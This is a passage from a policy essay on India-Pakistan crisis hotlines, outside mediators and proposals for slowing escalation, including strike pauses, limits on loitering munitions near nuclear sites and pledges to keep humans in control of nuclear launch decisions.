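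Still, the two officers used this line to end the fighting, which is more than a minor tactical matter. They could do so because Rubio had already carried promises between their governments. The hotline works well for passing on a decision that leaders have made, but much less well for reaching one, since a Director General cannot decide on his own to stop a war.

An outside government also helped with an earlier success, the best-known result of a bilateral channel. In February 2021 the two armies agreed to respect the 2003 ceasefire along the Line of Control, and the agreement lasted until the shelling of May 2025. The armies' Directors General announced it jointly, but Crisis Group's *India-Pakistan* (2025) credits secret talks that the United Arab Emirates facilitated.

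The line also belongs to the armies, but many of the most dangerous incidents now involve the air forces and navies. If an air force fires a missile by mistake, its officers have to tell their army before anyone can use the line, and the other army then has to tell its own air defences. According to Dawn, the two coast guards have their own link under a memorandum they signed on the same day as the missile-test agreement. This link does not cover the navies.

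The foreign secretaries' line should be able to reach further, because its users advise ministers. The two countries agreed on it in 2004 and planned to have it working by September 2005, according to Rediff's *Indo-Pak to notify before missile tests* (2005). As of 2024 nobody had used it in a crisis, according to the Stimson Center. A third line is unlikely to change that by itself, because the governments already had a way to call each other.

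### The lines in late 2026

The hotline was useful after the ceasefire of May 2025. In September 2025, Crisis Group reported that the Directors General had been in periodic contact since 12 May and had agreed to reduce troops along the international border in stages and return them to their earlier positions. It also found that both militaries supported a more permanent arrangement for calming incidents, but warned that a new crisis could disrupt the hotline. There is no public sign that either army has closed the hotline since.

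The political channels are in worse shape. Neither country has had an ambassador in the other's capital since 2019, and chargés d'affaires, who are more junior, run the missions. The governments last held expert talks on nuclear risks in December 2012. According to Crisis Group, Pakistan's prime minister has offered to restore relations, but Modi's government seems to have little interest.

On 15 September 2026 an Indian destroyer and a Pakistani patrol vessel collided in the Arabian Sea, without major damage. India accused the Pakistani ship of breaking the three-mile rule in the 1991 agreement on exercises, according to AsiaOne's *India protests to Pakistan over collision of naval ships at sea* (2026). Pakistan accused India of breaking the same agreement by manoeuvring dangerously close. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict Between India and Pakistan* adds that India places the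 collision in international waters and Pakistan in its own exclusive economic zone. Both can be right about the location, because an exclusive economic zone stretches up to 200 nautical miles from the coast and foreign warships may sail in it.

Then on 2 October Indian border guards shot three Pakistani civilians at the international border, killing two. Pakistan said they were unarmed, and India said that those involved had crossed illegally, according to CNA's *India, Pakistan summon top diplomats over border incident* (2026). Each government summoned the other's chargé d'affaires the next day, as they had after the collision. It is unclear whether the Directors General also spoke. Neither incident led to a military reply. However, no militant attack had preceded them, so they are weak evidence of whether anyone would answer the hotline in a crisis like that of May 2025.

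## Proposals for keeping time open to mediators

The direct lines between India and Pakistan have worked best for passing on decisions that leaders had already made. During a crisis, leaders have usually needed an outside government's help to reach those decisions, and since May 2025 it has become less clear which government both countries would listen to.

### Who could mediate next time

The United States is still the most likely mediator. According to South Asian Voices, it became the region's usual crisis manager because it had leverage over India and Pakistan, intelligence that let it see what was coming, and the political weight to press both countries. It still has the intelligence and much of the leverage, but it has lost a good deal of India's trust.

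Trump keeps claiming credit for the ceasefire. In early December 2026 he told a defence forum in California that he had threatened both prime ministers with a 300 per cent tariff and that they stopped shooting a day later, according to Free Press Journal's *Trump Takes Credit For Ending 2025 India-Pak Military Conflict Again* (2026). India says it never discussed trade with Washington during the fighting. Bisaria, the former Indian ambassador to Pakistan, told the BBC that American credibility in crises, established since Kargil, "has considerably gone down". Clary told the same reporter that India has become "somewhat less dependent on the US", so American pressure would probably hurt it less.

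These claims also give India a practical reason to be slow to respond to mediators. Trump announced the 2025 ceasefire 25 minutes after it took effect. An Indian prime minister who expects the next American call to be cited in a speech may prefer not to take it.

Washington's closeness to Pakistan's army chief, Munir, would help it mediate with Pakistan but hurt it with India. *Trump hails PM, CDF Munir for helping US clinch Iran deal* (Salamat, 2026) reports that Trump praised Munir and Sharif when Axios asked him which world leaders he respected. Trump and Munir also spoke by phone in August 2026, days before Munir was due in Tehran, according to three Pakistani sources in Al-Monitor's *Pakistan's Munir spoke to Trump ahead of Tehran visit, sources say* (2026). In a crisis the White House could probably reach Munir within minutes. But India might take an American warning about Pakistani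 plans, like the one Vance gave Modi, as a threat that Munir had asked Washington to deliver. Washington also needs Pakistan as a go-between with Iran, which could limit how hard it presses Pakistan, as its need for Pakistani supply routes did after the Mumbai attacks.

India's relations with the United States may recover. In November 2026 the Indian foreign minister said that the two countries had settled most issues in their trade talks, according to Outlook India's *India-US Trade Deal Nears Finish Line, Jaishankar Says Most Issues Resolved* (2026). Deshpande (2026), in *Patience Pays*, argues that Trump has little reason to pick new fights with India while trying to get out of the Iran war. India has also accepted American help in several crises while playing it down in public. Its anger over credit is therefore weak evidence that it would refuse a private call, though it is better evidence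 that India would take longer to believe the caller.

If either government does not answer or does not trust the mediator, the mediator will not get matching promises from both, even if the next strike is a week away. In 2019 the United States could do little in the 30 hours between the two air strikes, partly because Pakistan thought the Americans had taken India's side.

Saudi Arabia helped in May 2025, when Pakistan's foreign minister cited its assurances alongside Rubio's. On 7 August 2026 it signed the Mecca Joint Defence Agreement with Pakistan and Turkey. An armed attack on any of the three "shall be regarded as an attack against them all", according to *Pakistan-Saudi-Turkey Sign Mecca Defence Agreement* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency ANI. The three governments have not disclosed the full text, so outsiders cannot tell whether an Indian strike on militants in Pakistan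 would trigger the clause, a question analysts raise in Prokerala's *Mecca Joint Defence Agreement* (2026). In Ahmad's *Saudi-Pakistan-Türkiye Defence Pact* (2026), one former Indian diplomat sees the pact as a possible challenge to India, while another thinks it is mainly meant to deter Israel.

The pact's first test suggests that its members will not rush to fight for each other. Business Standard's *An untested promise* (2026) reports that within weeks the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen, were attacking Saudi cities and oil facilities, and Pakistan did not want to join any retaliation. Saudi Arabia could stay out of a war with India just as easily. It also has a new reason to end such a war quickly, before Pakistan asks it to honour the clause. But India now has to treat any Saudi message as coming from Pakistan's ally. *Pak pacts may fuel ‘overconfidence’* (Rana, 2026) reports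 another concern, raised in September 2026 by General Chauhan, India's former defence chief, that the new pacts could give Pakistan "some kind of an overconfidence" and lead it to miscalculate.

The United Arab Emirates has not joined the Mecca agreement, has lent Pakistan money and has good relations with India. It also hosted or arranged the secret talks behind the 2021 truce on the Line of Control. This makes it a good place for months of quiet talks, but it cannot offer anything like American intelligence on the night of a missile exchange. Qatar has recently passed drafts between Washington and Tehran, partly alongside Pakistan, but it has little public record of doing so between India and Pakistan and even less to threaten either country with.

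China can put pressure on Pakistan, as it reportedly did in 2008 by warning that it would not block UN sanctions. But India would find China the hardest mediator to accept, because Chinese engineers kept Pakistani equipment working during the 2025 fighting. India is repairing its relations with Beijing, but it turned down a Chinese envoy in 2019. China would be most useful talking to Pakistan while someone else talked to India.

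### Sorting the proposals

Under the time-to-halt sum, proposals either make mediators faster or delay the next dangerous strike. Mediators can carry out most of the first kind without anyone's permission, but India or Pakistan has to adopt the second kind.

| Proposal | What it would change | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| A rehearsed crisis plan | The time Washington takes to step in | Washington |
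| Named contacts | The time it takes to reach the people who command | Washington and each army |
| Shared satellite images | The time it takes to get matching promises | Washington, and a recipient who trusts it |
| AI tools for mediators | The time it takes to notice danger and check messages | The mediator |
| Pauses between rounds | The time before the next strike | India and Pakistan together |
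| Prime minister's approval for strikes near nuclear sites | The time before the most dangerous strikes | Each country alone |
| Limits on autonomous search | The risk of an accident near a nuclear site | Each country alone |
| No AI in nuclear launch decisions | The time leaders have to think before nuclear use | Each country alone |

### A plan ready on the shelf

Elizabeth Threlkeld is the main advocate of a rehearsed American plan. Her article *Why the Next India-Pakistan War Will Escalate* (2026) urges the United States and its partners to develop and test a playbook for rapid decisions and to support quiet channels between New Delhi and Islamabad. She thinks Trump's boasts will make mediation harder. She also warns, in a passage quoted by Dawn, that Washington "may struggle to support de-escalation in a faster-moving, unfamiliar crisis".

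A useful plan would specify who calls whom, in what order, and what event starts the calls. For example, any missile landing beyond the Line of Control might trigger calls to both capitals within an hour. The plan would list the inducements and threats the White House had already approved. It could also commit American officials to let India announce any halt first, although only the president could keep that promise.

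In May 2025 such a plan might have started the calls early enough to keep Pakistan's retaliation smaller. It would have helped more in 2019, when Lisa Curtis wanted one at the White House. It might then have stopped senior officials from publicly backing India before anyone had thought about how Pakistan would respond.

But a standing American plan might encourage risk-taking. Husain Haqqani, a former Pakistani diplomat, told the BBC that Pakistan's strategy has been to escalate quickly so that fear of nuclear war brings in outsiders. Umer Farooq, an analyst in Islamabad, said that many there expect Washington and the Gulf capitals to step in again. Keeping the plan secret would not change this much, since they base this expectation on what outsiders did in past crises.

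A mediation plan could fix the offer on the first day and withdraw part of it after each new strike. This could weaken the objection of critics who assume that the offer grows each time the rivals refuse it. Washington would have to be willing to make these cuts in the middle of a missile exchange, and both rivals might doubt that it would.

A plan also cannot make a president want to mediate. Washington was slow to act in May 2025 mainly because its leaders thought the war was none of their business. A plan modelled on that crisis might not suit the next one. Brookings' *Lessons for the next India-Pakistan war* points out that India has already hit Muridke and Bahawalpur, the two most symbolic militant sites on its list, and may feel it has to choose military or intelligence targets next time. Pakistan's army would then have its own losses to avenge from the first night, and mediators would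 have to call Munir first.

*How Technology Is Breaking Crisis Management In Nuclear South Asia* recommends that major powers agree beforehand on what they will tell India and Pakistan, since all of them will intervene early. They managed this in 2002, when even China supported the American effort. It would be harder now that Saudi Arabia and Turkey have promised to defend Pakistan.

### Contacts who can give the order

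The next delay is finding the person who can stop the strikes. In Pakistan that is now clearly Munir. In India, Modi decides whether to fight, but Chauhan seems to have approved the Sargodha strike himself. Mediators would therefore need contacts in both India's military headquarters and the prime minister's office. Each contact needs deputies to cover sleep and meetings, and every office should follow the call-back rule that would have stopped the 2008 hoax.

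Quicker telephone contact could have saved up to 15 hours in 2025. The halt took effect 19½ hours after Vance rang Modi at 9:30 pm. If Rubio had reached Munir at the same moment, instead of 11 hours later, and everything else had taken as long as it did, the firing would have stopped at about 6 am, three hours after India hit Nur Khan but well before the strike on Sargodha. If India's officer had also taken the Pakistani call at once, instead of four hours later, the halt would have come at about 2 am, about forty minutes before the Nur Khan strike. This is a best case, because neither side was ready to stop at 9:30 pm, but it shows how much of the delay came from people who could not or would not get to a telephone.

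Crisis Group wants India and Pakistan to set up a secret channel with each other at the highest political level and keep it open between crises. It admits the channel would be unlikely to settle the main disputes at first. *How Technology Is Breaking Crisis Management In Nuclear South Asia* proposes hotlines that are always open and carry video and data as well as voice, and a separate line for missile accidents. The essay describes both as achievable if politicians want them, but advance warning of strikes as unlikely. The accident line would have helped most after the stray missile of March 2022.

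Aizaz Chaudhry, a former Pakistani foreign secretary, also sees an urgent need for ways to defuse crises (Chaudhry (2026), in *How do Pakistan and India go from conflict to dialogue?*). The Indian government is less interested. Outlook India's *What India’s Post Op-Sindoor Strategy Means For Pakistan* (2026) describes a policy that leaves less and less room for talks. One unofficial channel has reopened, according to Singh (2026), in *What’s Driving India-Pakistan's Track-II Talks After Operation Sindoor*. (Track II means meetings of people such as retired officials and scholars, who can float ideas but cannot promise anything.)

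The main objection to better communication lines is that the people on them sometimes refuse to talk, as Pakistan did on 7 May 2025 and India, by Chauhan's account, did three days later. A video screen would not have changed either decision. American calls to Indian generals would also annoy New Delhi, which insists that the two armies settle such crises through their own hotline. A contact list is still worth the small effort because some delays are accidental, and an unanswered call can look like preparation for war, as Rice feared in 2008.

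### Pictures for both sides

A mediator with satellites can show each rival what the other is doing. American images of Indian forces prompted useful diplomacy in the 2001–02 standoff. Images showing no unusual activity at storage sites might have shortened Pompeo's calls in 2019, if the United States had them and was willing to share them. *How Technology Is Breaking Crisis Management In Nuclear South Asia* notes that satellite images helped outside governments check both sides' claims that year.

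Damage assessments are riskier to share. In May 2025, an accurate American report that most Pakistani missiles had missed could have given Pakistan's leaders a reason to fire again. A sensible mediator would show each side that the other is not preparing to attack, and volunteer damage reports only to calm fears, for instance by showing that a nuclear site is intact.

That restraint may not work for long. Commercial satellites can reveal much of the same damage, and AI-assisted assessment would let each army learn sooner which of its strikes had missed. A photograph that proves a missile unit is staying put also gives its location, which can help the other side target it. Washington would therefore have to blur its pictures or only describe them, and the recipient would have to take its word. India would find that harder than it did in 2002. American officials also have reason to hesitate,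 because India published, without asking, some of the intelligence they shared after the Mumbai attacks.

### AI on the mediator's side

The tools that help armies find targets could also help mediators. Software could detect missile launchers leaving their garrisons, translate statements within seconds, compare a recording of a general with known samples of his voice, and record each side's promises. It could also check a draft ceasefire for gaps. The parties to the April 2026 text that Pakistan helped draft disagreed about whether it covered Lebanon, and a language model asked to list the places where there was fighting would very likely have flagged this ambiguity.

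In their paper on smaller wars, Kempkey and her colleagues expect mediation to get harder but think such tools might offset the damage. In May 2025 the tools would have been most useful against fakes, such as the forged recording of a Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert. The tools would have saved a few hours at most, because Washington had known about the war for days without intervening.

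False alarms are the main danger. In December 2008, American analysts had to distinguish a seasonal exercise from preparations for war. A system that confused the two could lead a vice president to phone in a false warning, and the government that received it might prepare to strike first. A human analyst can make the same mistake, but software might repeat it every time an army trains. Mediators should therefore use these tools to sort and check material, and have someone look at the original images before anyone warns a prime minister.

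### Pauses between rounds

In a planned pause, each side would commit in advance, either publicly or privately through a mediator, to wait a fixed time before its next round of strikes. Past crises have included unplanned pauses, such as Pakistan's wait for daylight in 2019 and the quieter days between the night strikes of 2025.

A 24-hour pause would have covered the 19½ hours it took to reach a halt in May 2025. A 12-hour pause would have been too short unless better contacts had also cut that time to about 8½ hours. Proposals that speed up mediation therefore make shorter pauses useful, and shorter pauses are easier to ask for.

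Few people in either government are likely to sponsor a pause. The scholar Rabia Akhtar comes closest to advocating one, arguing in the Belfer Center's *Escalation Gone Meta* that the best deterrent between two countries with assured nuclear forces is to "refrain from an immediate and impulsive response". A pause after 7 May 2025 might have prevented the two nights of drone attacks and India's strikes on Pakistani radars.

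A pause favours whichever government struck last, because it can claim victory, repair its runways and reload while the other has to explain to its public why it is doing nothing. India's rule that it must strike last would prevent it from pausing after a Pakistani strike, and analysts such as Raman already object to delay. Pakistan would be no more willing to pause after an Indian strike.

One answer is to start the pause only after the side that was attacked has replied once, so that each can point to a strike of its own. The crisis of 2019 ended roughly like this. But India would then object, because it would have to accept that Pakistan had the last word. India might accept that if the reply did little harm, as in 2019, but it has less reason to now. Lalwani, Arya and Brostoff (2026), in *Deep Learning From Operation Sindoor*, conclude that India believes it can fight a conventional war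 without crossing Pakistan's nuclear threshold.

A pause agreement would also have to define a strike. Brookings puts drones in a "murky middle ground" between shelling, which both armies treat as routine, and missiles, which alarm them. Pakistan denied the drone attacks that India blamed on it in May 2025. If a pause had been in force, India could have accused Pakistan of breaking it, and Pakistan could have made the same accusation when India responded. A mediator with its own radar or satellite data would have to judge who had broken the pause, and both sides would have to accept its ruling.

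A neutral inquiry could create another kind of pause, before any fighting starts. On 26 April 2025 Sharif offered to take part in a neutral investigation of the Pahalgam attack. Indian officials dismissed the idea because, they said, Pakistan had used earlier evidence to "cover its tracks". Brookings adds that India's partners have largely stopped asking for proof and now accept its view that calls for an inquiry are a way of stalling. India's complaint is fair, given the failed prosecutions after the Mumbai attacks. An inquiry could work only if it had a deadline and an outside government promised to penalize Pakistan for obstructing it. Even then, India would be relying on that government, as it did in 2008. Yusuf and Zeb think the only smart policy is to prevent crises, and an inquiry comes closest to that of the proposals here.

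### Strikes and searches near nuclear sites

A narrower rule would slow only the few strikes most likely to cause a nuclear scare. Each country would draw up a list of sensitive places, including nuclear headquarters and storage sites, and require the prime minister's personal approval for any strike near them. Software could propose such a target, but a commander with advance permission to strike could not approve it.

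Nobody has published who approved the strike on Nur Khan. Modi was with his commanders that night and may well have approved it, in which case the rule would have changed nothing. The rule might have changed the strike on Sargodha, near the Kirana Hills. Chauhan would have had to ask Modi, whose staff might by then have known that Pakistan was trying to call. A mediator would also have needed to persuade only Modi.

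The existing ban on attacking nuclear installations held through the 2025 fighting, according to the Belfer Center, so the two governments can keep a promise of this kind. But human approval can become a formality. American forces probably hit a school in Minab during the Iran war, even though they say people approved every target. The rule should work better for a handful of sites than for thousands of targets. More seriously, Pakistan could move missiles or aircraft into the protected areas. A circle of 10 kilometres around its nuclear headquarters would also cover Nur Khan and much of Rawalpindi, where the army has its own headquarters, and India would refuse to treat all that as off limits. Since the rule requires approval but does not forbid strikes, India might accept it as a private instruction to its own forces, without giving Pakistan the list of sites.

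Loitering munitions need a separate limit because their point of impact is set after launch. Before launch, operators would set a search area clear of nuclear sites. If a munition found no target, it would fly to a safe place and destroy itself before its fuel ran low. This might have prevented the crash at Kirana Hills, if Chauhan's account is right.

The limit would make some military targets harder to attack. The hills are only about ten kilometres from the air base at Sargodha, so a wide enough margin would have kept India's munitions from searching for some of the base's radars. The air force would have had to leave those radars alone or hit them with weapons aimed at fixed points. Spoofing, which feeds false position signals to a drone, could also cause a munition to cross the boundary by mistake. Brookings reports that both sides used it in 2025. Pakistan would have no way to check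 the settings. The rule is still worth adopting for India's own sake, since a crash near a nuclear site could start a fight that India did not choose.

### Pledges on AI and the two countries' positions

President Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made similar commitments. India and Pakistan could exchange the same promise, but there is no public sign that they have.

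India and Pakistan have taken opposite sides in international talks on military AI. In 2013 Pakistan was the first country to call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Its defence minister, Khawaja Asif, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that countries should prohibit AI weapons that lack meaningful human control, and he cited India's use of autonomous munitions that May. India considers a binding treaty premature and prefers to leave the subject to talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any country can block a decision. In December 2023 it was one of four countries to vote against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, which 152 countries, including Pakistan, supported. India also did not join the call to action that the United States and China endorsed at the first summit on military AI, held in The Hague that year.

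Pakistan's position suits a country that expects to face a larger and richer army, though Pakistan has still used large numbers of drones. India wants to keep its options open because it is also competing with China. A general treaty between them is therefore unlikely soon. A promise about nuclear launch decisions would be easier, since neither side would have to give up a weapon it now has.

The pledge would not have changed any past crisis. Neither country is known to have given software a role in deciding whether to use nuclear weapons, and neither keeps those weapons ready for immediate use. Critics can fairly call the pledge symbolic, and nobody could verify it. It would matter more if Pakistan ever moved its short-range nuclear missiles forward in a ground war and looked for quicker ways to decide whether to fire them.

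The pledge also does not cover software that advises the people who decide, which is the more likely problem. If a program wrongly labelled an incoming BrahMos as nuclear, a human would still be in charge, but the error would push that person towards the wrong choice. The two governments could go further and promise not to act on a warning of nuclear attack until a weapon had landed and they knew what it was. Pakistan could have kept such a promise at Nur Khan, but its generals would be reluctant to tell India in advance that they would wait to be hit.
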